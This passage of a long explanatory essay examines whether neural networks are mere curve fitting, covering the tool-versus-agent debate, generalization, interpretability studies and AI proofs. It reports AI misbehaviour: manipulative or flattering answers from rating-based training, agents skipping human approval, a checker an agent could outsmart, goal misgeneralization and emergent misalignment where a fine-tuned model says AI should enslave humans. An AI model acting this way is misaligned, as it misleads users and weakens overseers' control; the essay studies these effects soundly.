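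Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that, according to conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being very sure of it. Anyone greedy enough to ignore this would also ignore theories of safe AI, he argued, so the remedy was security against reckless programmers. He did not discuss the possibility that ordinary customers would want agents and respectable companies would compete to sell them.

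In his answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky pointed out, among other things, that most software acts without asking permission. Computers move data around in memory, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software that makes suggestions is a small minority, and people overestimate its share because it is the part they see.

Yudkowsky also argued that a tool is less safe than it sounds. Users can usually tell when a route planner is wrong, but to learn why a chess computer recommends a move, they would need to read a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, nobody may be able to check the reasoning. Scoring the system on how well people understand its answers, the obvious remedy, would give it an incentive to influence what they believe. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a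 commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide in despair, which fulfills the prediction and eliminates the disease at no cost.

Whether a real system would behave like this depends on how people train it. Training a network on a fixed collection of text doesn't reward it for how its answers affect readers, because the text was written before the network produced any answers, but training a chatbot on users' ratings does. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it attributed this partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT was only answering questions at the time, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's terms. This supports Yudkowsky, although flattery is very different from his example.

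### Gwern on why tools become agents

Gwern took up the objection that Karnofsky had dismissed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). If a decision takes 100 seconds, split evenly between the machine and a human reviewer, removing the reviewer doubles the speed. If the machine then becomes ten times faster, the decision takes 55 seconds with the reviewer and 5 without, so removing the reviewer makes it eleven times faster. The speedup from removing the reviewer therefore grows as the machine improves.

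The human check may also become less useful. Gwern cites advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Maes had accepted that people who delegate a task stop learning how to do it, and saw no harm in this as long as an agent was available. But losing the skill does harm even then, because people can no longer tell when the agent is wrong.

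Gwern argued that Google Maps was a poor example of a tool. A single driver can ignore its advice, but when huge numbers of drivers follow it, they change the traffic it was meant to describe, and residents of Los Angeles have complained about the results. If nearly everyone follows the plan they are shown, Karnofsky's second step, explaining the plan to a person, has much the same effect as carrying it out.

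Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to use. An agent can do anything a tool can do by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This argument uses the word "agent" very broadly. Gwern counts a network's attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others, as a kind of action. By that standard, almost every language model was an agent from the start, including those that only completed sentences. The argument about speed doesn't rely on this broad definition, since it depends only on what buyers will pay for.

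Gwern gave an early commercial example. YouTube had used a network to predict which video a person would watch next, then replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning. The new network could raise its score by changing what viewers wanted as well as by predicting it. Users would hardly have noticed the difference, and the new network was still the sort of low-stakes recommender that Maes had in mind.

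In 2023, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a post on LessWrong, asked who had been right. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing chatbots, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

Another commenter recalled a story MIRI used in 2017, in which someone orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Wiener had told the same story in 1960 and compared machines to genies that take wishes literally. When someone asked GPT-4 how to fill a cauldron, it understood that they didn't want a flood. Fitting the network to an enormous amount of human writing had given it a good sense of what people usually mean, which is evidence against the expectation that the first general systems would be literal-minded. That understanding is less reassuring in a system that has learned to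 score well by doing something other than what people mean.

### Drexler's services and Bengio's scientist

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, defended the tool side again in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected that people who study superintelligence usually imagine a mind inside a rational agent, a picture that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He started instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and what the systems do, providing services by performing tasks.

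The slides for Drexler (2019), *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the argument step by step. Research and development is a collection of tasks. Automating those tasks speeds up the creation of new services, some of which automate more research. If this continues long enough, there will be a service for everything people can do, without anybody having built a single agent that does it all. Agents are available to those who want them, but Drexler described them as products "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves", in a sentence quoted on the EA Forum.

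Drexler labelled the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the descriptive part has a mixed record. Companies do sell AI as a service, often for bounded tasks, and AI companies use their own models to help with research, as he expected. But the services did not stay separate. A single language model translates, writes programs, summarizes contracts and plans holidays, and the companies that sell it have worked hard to make it act on its own. Agents are products, as he said, and are now among the most important ones.

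Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* with colleagues in 2025. The paper proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals and no ability to act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Karnofsky had expected tools to appear by default, but Bengio and his colleagues observed that the leading companies were concentrating on agents, and thought that somebody would have to build the alternative deliberately.

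Bengio's group proposed that a Scientist AI could replace the slow human reviewer. It could estimate the probability that each of an agent's proposed actions would cause serious harm, and block those above a threshold. Because it would work at machine speed, it would cause much less delay than the check in Gwern's argument. But an agent that searches hard enough may find the checker's mistakes, as in Belrose and Pope's hospital example. Bengio's group hoped that honest estimates of uncertainty would help, because the checker could refuse to approve actions when its uncertainty was high in unfamiliar situations. The design still needs testing and has no commercial record to compare with the older forecasts.

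### How language models became agents

As of 2026, AI companies sell language models that write and test programs, search the web and operate other software, often for hours without help. Karnofsky was wrong, and Gwern right, about whether advanced AI would remain a tool by default. It is less clear whether the networks themselves or the people who used them caused the shift from tools to agents.

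The first step toward agents required no change to the network. A programmer extends the ordinary code loop that draws a chatbot's tokens, so that when the text contains a command, such as a web search, the code carries it out and adds the result to the text. Auto-GPT, a popular project from the spring of 2023, did this with GPT-4. Its agents could carry out actions, but they tended to lose track of the task or repeat themselves.

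This seems to support Karnofsky's division into two steps, because the network calculates, separate code executes, and anyone can delete that code. It also fits Davis's view that engineers make a system an agent by connecting other things to a fitted function.

The network still contributed a lot. Samuel's polynomial could not have booked a flight with the same loop around it, whereas GPT-4 could make some progress because its training text was full of people making plans, following instructions and recovering from mistakes. Gwern added a note to the 2016 essay saying that the idea of a tool developing an agent's habits had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. Karnofsky's opponents could now point to something neither side had predicted in 2012, a system with no built-in goal that could imitate one that had goals.

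Companies then trained the networks to be better at it by giving them long tasks, such as fixing a fault in a large program, and rewarding success. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could use a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for a customer. Karnofsky's two steps are harder to separate after such training. Deleting the loop still stops the model from acting, but its parameters now contain habits of persistence and working around obstacles, which can show in the plans it writes for a person to carry out. Whether these habits amount to a learned optimizer is a separate question.

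Human approval eroded much as Gwern expected, and in a way Karnofsky had himself described. In 2012 he suggested that people might let an AI skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic released in 2025, asked by default before it ran most commands. It also had an option to stop asking, with the word "dangerously" in its name. Programmers who have approved the same harmless command fifty times have an understandable reason to use that option.

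The move to agents came mostly from what people built and rewarded, and they did it because agents are worth more. This supports Davis and Drexler on the mechanism. It gives little support to the idea that a network trained only to predict text would have begun pursuing its own projects. People who call networks curve fitting most want to dispel that idea.

The curve-fitting description does not support the step from "fitted function" to "tool". Anyone who took that step in 2012 or 2019 would have forecast the wrong products, because the description leaves out the code around the network, the choice of reward and the customers. It is not very reassuring that people chose to build agents, because the choice came mostly from respectable companies responding to demand, and that demand has grown.

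Samuel's side has also lost an advantage it had in 1960, when he could point to the one term in his program that defined its task and knew what would happen if he reversed its sign. Developers of a language model choose the tasks and scores used in training, but they can't find out what the model is trying to do by reading any single one of its billions of parameters.

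## Whether fitted networks go beyond their data

Samuel's checkers program evaluated common positions well and rare ones badly, as a statistician would expect of a fitted function. Textbooks warned that a function with more parameters than examples would overfit, and that even a well-fitted function might be unreliable on inputs unlike the examples. Neural networks with more parameters than examples have worked well so often that engineers no longer follow the first warning. The second has held up better, but it doesn't specify how different an input must be to count as unfamiliar, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

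### Memorizing random labels

Suppose a buyer plots a few hundred mangoes by colour and softness, and a straight line separates the good ones from the bad. A straight line could not do this for most ways of labelling the mangoes, so the buyer has probably found a real pattern. A curve that can bend around every mango would have separated them whatever their labels, so its success is not evidence of a pattern.

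Statistical learning theory turns this intuition into theorems, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains for non-specialists. The capacity of a set of functions is, roughly, its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is low and there are enough training examples, every function in the set probably has about the same error on new examples as on the training examples. The theorems assume that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

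Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could explain the success of neural networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 photographs for training. After training several networks on the true labels, they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. These are the results for two of them, without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

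| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-layer, fully connected | 1,735,178 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer, fully connected | 1,735,178 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Inception, an image-recognition network, had about 33 parameters for each training photograph in this experiment. It could memorize 50,000 meaningless labels, so its perfect score on the true labels was not by itself evidence that it had learned anything beyond those labels. But after training on the true labels, it also classified 86% of new photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

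Training on random labels produced networks that memorize noise. This rules out one possible defense of the old theory, that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple part of what a network can represent. The fully connected network had slightly more parameters than Inception and the same perfect training score, but did 33 points worse on new photographs. Neither the number of parameters nor the quality of the fit can explain that difference, so it has to come from the design. Inception applies the same small filters all over a picture, and a fully connected network does not.

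### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". Belkin and colleagues then tried simple networks of many sizes on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, training only the last layer of each.

As the models grew, the error on new digits fell and then rose, as textbook theory predicts. The error peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, just enough to fit every example, and a model of that size could not classify new digits at all. With still more features, the error fell again and ended up lower than that of the best smaller model. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and found it in both random forests and neural networks.

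With 10,000 features, there is essentially one way to fit all the examples, even if it is contorted. Larger models can fit them in many ways, and training can find a smoother one. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with randomly placed relu units, the overall size of the weights was 695 with 40 units and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 units was visibly smoother.

The ten-unit network from the four-point example can show how training reaches such a solution. Suppose the bends stay fixed and the ten output weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the first three weights to 1, 2 and 2, and leaves the other seven at zero because their gradient is zero. No other perfect fit has smaller weights. The seven spare units therefore don't disturb the fit between 0 and 3, but the same small-weight solution gives 44 instead of 100 at x = 10.

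The old worry hardly applies to many language models anyway. GPT-3, for example, had fewer parameters than training tokens.

### Whether existing theory already explained this

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argued that these results can be explained and also occur in other kinds of models, although many papers had presented them as a mystery peculiar to deep learning. Physicists had described double descent by 1989. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduced the results of the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. A polynomial with powers of x up to 150 did the same on simpler data, provided that the fitting procedure penalized higher powers more heavily. This polynomial fits a straight line to points on a line, because that is the perfect fit with the smallest penalty, but it can also bend to pass through points that are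 pure noise.

Wilson's recipe is a very flexible set of functions combined with a preference for simple ones. An established theorem, which Wilson argues the field had neglected, gives a guarantee for this combination. In a simplified form, with 95% probability:

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((0.69 × bits + 3) / (2 × examples))

"Bits" is the length of the trained model after compression, in a code chosen before anyone looks at the data. The formula does not include the number of parameters. If a model makes no errors on 50,000 training photographs and compresses to 2,000 bits, the formula guarantees an error of at most 12%. Storing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, so for a model that has memorized them the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. The formula therefore distinguishes the two Inception runs, which a parameter count cannot do. Wilson cites a calculation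 of this type that put the CIFAR-10 error of a real network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the mathematics but not the explanation. The guarantee is useful only if models that fit the data are also compressible, which the theorem does not ensure. For that to happen, photographs and sentences must contain patterns with short descriptions in the chosen code, and training must favour those patterns. The older theorems needed no such assumption about the world. They think calling the preference for short descriptions "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

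Wilson seems right that large networks do not contradict any theorem, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that Wilson's account ultimately rests on an unexplained fact about the data. But their dispute is only about new examples from the same source as the training set. Wilson's guarantee, like the older ones, does not cover distribution shift.

### A network that does clock arithmetic

None of this shows what a network computes when it gets a new example right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out almost completely for one small network. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because the count starts again at 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

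The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but got nearly all the others wrong. If training had stopped there, this would have been a textbook case of overfitting. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the pairs outside the training set rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the final network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the number a by an angle A that is k × a/113 of a full turn, and treats b the same way. Adding the numbers then means adding the angles, which the network does with an identity from school trigonometry:

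cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A matching identity holds for the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c, with angle C, by computing cos(A + B − C), which is 1 when c is right and usually lower when it is wrong.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, an answer 8 too high about 1.4, and an answer 1 too high about −2.

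Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had only been making the network's predictions worse.

The researchers could also follow how the procedure developed. The network memorized its training examples for the first 1,400 passes. Between then and pass 9,400 it built the trigonometric procedure while its scores hardly changed, and over the next few thousand passes it got rid of what it had memorized. This happened because of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Memorizing takes larger parameters than the trigonometric procedure, so weight decay gradually favoured the procedure. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never learned to add pairs outside their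 training data.

"A function fitted to 3,800 examples" accurately describes this network at both pass 1,400 and pass 14,000. Training accuracy was about the same at both points, but at pass 1,400 the network had something like a lookup table, and by pass 14,000 it had a method that works for all 12,769 pairs. The description leaves out the method, which determines how the network answers a new question. It also leaves out weight decay, which came from the researchers rather than the data.

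The example has limits. The network has symbols for only 113 numbers, so it went beyond its training examples only to new sums of those same numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one layer, and nobody has understood a large language model in comparable detail.

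### An Othello board inside a network

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorize.

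The researchers suspected that the network was keeping track of the board. To test this, they trained probes, small separate models that predict the state of each square from the numbers inside the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recounts that their best probes were right 88% to 98% of the time. Simple linear probes were right only 76% to 79% of the time when they labeled pieces as black or white. A 2023 follow-up showed that linear probes did much better when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move.

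A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that this worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. That result is hard to explain if the network had only stored which moves tend to follow which.

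The network's picture of the board is imperfect, though. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1% near the end. They also cite a 2024 result that a version trained on real championship games might predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced a small fraction of that version's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

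The two versions were trained on very different data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists about 24 million games of random legal moves in one set and 132,588 championship games in the other. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games can do well without learning what happens after a bad move. An engineer who had looked at both datasets could have predicted which network would fail.

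### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, provide the best-known evidence on the other side. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly, and when they searched for a formula to summarize its predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not include the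 distance. For a comparison model given the true positions, velocities and masses, the search produced Newton's law every time.

Researchers ran a similar test with Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different move sequences that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Learning the game first had not helped the transformer recognize that two boards were the same, though it did help networks of four other designs. When the researchers retrained a network to report whole boards, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct, so it had learned about as much of the board as its original task required.

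This also suggests why the orbit network missed gravity. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse. Johannes Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who has seen enough of an ellipse can continue it without knowing about forces. The training task therefore didn't reward the network for learning the forces behind the orbits.

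In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

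With 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With only two positions, they read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are too few to trace an ellipse, but they give the planet's location and speed, which is all that Newton's method needs.

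Liu and colleagues describe this difference as "a curve-fitter or a physicist", which is misleading because gradient descent fitted both networks to the same orbits. Their test was also easier than the original because the sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. And being able to read the force with a probe doesn't show that the network would apply it to a new problem. Still, the experiment weakens the conclusion that transformers can't represent Newtonian forces. It also complicates the idea that deeper understanding always lowers the loss, since the network that traced ellipses made better long-range predictions.

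### Theorems that nobody had proved

These experiments use small networks so researchers can know the right answer. Researchers can test large networks with open problems in mathematics, because a proof of an open problem can't be in the training data and a computer can check the proof.

The sceptics were right at first. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the website Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions that others had already published.

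In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the answer. This time Bloom co-signed a paper supporting the result. A mathematician quoted by The Decoder said that ideas from number theory turned out to be much more relevant to such questions "than we suspected".

OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and that only 21% were counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs by 10 October. It published its prompts for only ten, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model had on the rest.

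Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It states, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. Yang (2026) reports in DoNews that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and that the new proof covers every dimension. Its key step is an equation that the model constructed for the purpose. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

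Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that the same announcement included a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that there is a certain limit on how quickly any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. A model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have generated text supporting the hypothesis.

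### What "interpolation" still rules out

People who call neural networks curve fitting often say that the networks only interpolate their training data. In the four-point example this is clear, since 1.5 lies between 1 and 2. Statisticians also say that a function interpolates when it passes through every training example, which leaves open how it behaves on all other inputs. It is not obvious how either meaning applies to a proof.

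The claim that neural networks only interpolate is testable if "interpolating" means copying. It was correct about the Erdős problems in October 2025 and wrong about local smoothing a year later, when there was no general proof to copy.

Going beyond the data might instead mean combining ideas that people already had. The mathematician Henry Yuen described an AI proof of this kind, for a problem he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that the proof starts where his own paper stopped, then uses techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other fields. OpenAI's September proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can break down led to a dispute about who had the idea. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster alleged the company took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent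 Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

Human mathematicians also mostly combine known ideas, and nobody has specified in advance which combinations a fitted network should be unable to find. Without that, no result could disprove the claim that these networks only recombine what is in their data. Chollet did make a testable claim in 2017, that programming was beyond such networks, and he turned out to be wrong.

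One testable version of the curve-fitting claim is that models succeed less often as problems get further from published work, with distance measured in a way chosen beforehand. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported no result would be good for testing this. If the model failed mainly where the literature is thin, the framing would have been useful for predicting its failures. "Interpolation" would no longer explain much about what these models can do if the failures were unrelated to the literature.

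### Using the framing in a risk estimate

The curve-fitting framing is a good guide to where a network will be unreliable. It leads engineers to ask what the data left out, which would have exposed the championship Othello network's weakness before anyone ran it. The orbit network shows that even nearly perfect predictions on new cases of the same kind are little evidence that a network will do well on a related task.

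The assumption that a fitted model can only return what people have already worked out is a poor guide to the most a network can do. Someone who relied on it in 2025 would have put the chance of these proofs close to zero. People make the same assumption when they reassure others that a model can't tell an attacker anything that isn't already on the internet, and it is no more reliable there.

Unreliability also reduces some risks much more than others. OpenAI's model got results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried, but it was still one of the most productive releases in the history of mathematics, because proofs are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm. A criminal who can test an attack on a private copy of the target software can also tolerate nine failures for each success, while a doctor can't. An engineer who has watched a network fail on unfamiliar inputs has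 good reason to keep it away from patients, but much less reason to think it harmless when used by someone who can keep trying. Those failures also don't show whether a network that stays skilful in a new situation will keep the aims its designers intended.

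## Whether fitted networks pursue goals

The agent that sought red things instead of doors was a thought experiment, but researchers have since produced the same fault in real networks. They have also looked for planning inside a chess program and measured how often commercial agents cheat. Few people on any side of the argument wrote down forecasts before these experiments, so we have to work out what their arguments implied to judge who predicted the results better.

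### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing them.

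Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that chose at random among three moves to the right did almost as well, at 55.50%, because the coin often lies in a runner's path. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

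Ordinary curve fitting can explain this. Suppose a much simpler agent calculates a score and runs right if it is positive and left if it is negative:

score = α × (steps to the coin) + (1 − α) × (steps to the end)

Steps to the left count as negative. In training, the coin is always at the end, so the two distances are equal and the score is the same for every value of α. An agent with α = 1 follows the coin and an agent with α = 0 heads for the end, but they behave identically in every training level. The gradient for α is zero, as it was for the seven spare units in the four-point example, so training doesn't push α toward any particular value. Suppose the coin is now three steps to the agent's left and the end is five steps to its right. The score for moving right is −3α + 5(1 − α), or 5 − 8α, so the agent goes left for the coin only if α is above 0.625.

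The same reasoning suggests a remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In the simplified agent, only those levels change α, so the other 98% don't undo their effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

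Agents' behaviour in other games was harder to fix or predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. An engineer who studied the training data would have known that colour and shape always went together, but not which of them the network would follow.

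People who stress the limits of curve fitting would have correctly predicted trouble when the coin moved, but they had less reason to expect that the agent would stay good at running and jumping. Hubinger and colleagues had described this combination of failure and retained skill in 2019, so they have the best claim to having forecast the result. But following Davis's advice to study the training data would have revealed both the problem and a fix. CoinRun also doesn't show that the agent searches for anything, and Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a learned optimizer.

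The agent may not have had a single goal. The training method produces an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic had learned to value the end wall, and gave its highest estimates next to it whether or not a coin was there. But the actor had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, it ran through in all 114 trials.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable a path would be if the system were heading for some destination with how probable it would be if the system followed fixed rules without one. In tests on a small grid, a path that led competently to the wrong square got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck got 0.0674. The measure separates skilful failures from clumsy ones, but it is based only on behaviour,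 so it can't show whether the system plans. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on neural networks. The full engine uses ordinary code to search through moves. The researchers removed that code and kept only the network that suggests moves. This network processes each position once, yet it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could in principle have reached that level with many rules of thumb about what good moves look like.

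The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They dropped the ones Leela got wrong and the ones a weaker version of the network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those easier puzzles, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that chooses the knight move by looking ahead must represent the rook's move to h4 before anyone has played it.

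Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the numbers for one square from the changed version into the original. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the right move, the replaced numbers had held information it used to choose that move.

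The square of White's second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Copying its numbers in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For even the most influential of the other squares, excluding the square of the first move and the one the researchers had changed, the effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

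The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Erasing this connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the probability from 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Using a simple probe, they could also read White's best second move from the network with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead and do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so we can't infer from finding a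 planning mechanism that it will decide the move.

Anthropic researchers reported something similar in a language model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented a possible last word for the second line before starting that line. When the researchers suppressed the word, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

These results count most against the view that fitted networks only match patterns. They support Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training on varied problems can favour a general procedure over stored rules. But that argument also needs a network that compares whole plans against an objective of its own, and nobody has shown that Leela does this. Leela's apparent aim, winning at chess, is also the one its designers chose.

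Davis had conceded that a function could work like this, so the chess results don't refute the tool view, but they do make it less comforting. In Davis's account of AlphaGo, the search is in code that engineers wrote and can delete. Some of Leela's look-ahead, however, is in its parameters and remained after the researchers removed the search code.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues called this effect of the training "emergent misalignment".

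According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. So flawed code alone did not cause the change. It also mattered whether the user had asked for the flawed code or the assistant had inserted it without saying so.

Hardly anyone predicted this result. Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list that mixed the real results with invented ones, and they found the real ones highly surprising. Someone who expects narrow training to have narrow effects would have predicted a model that writes bad code and is otherwise normal. So would someone relying on Davis's slogan that "the model is the dataset". Theories of scheming didn't predict the result either, since a model hiding its aims would not tell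 a stranger that it wants to enslave people.

Curve fitting at least explains why training a model on some inputs can change its outputs on others. In the four-point example, if we change the output at x = 3 from 9 to 4, the best straight line becomes y = 1.5x. Its output at x = 0 rises from −1 to 0, although the example there hasn't changed, because the same two parameters determine the whole line. In a lookup table, changing one entry would leave the others as they were. A language model is more like the line, since it uses many of the same parameters for code and for conversation. But we couldn't predict from the arithmetic alone that a model that learns to write insecure code will start to sound malicious in conversation.

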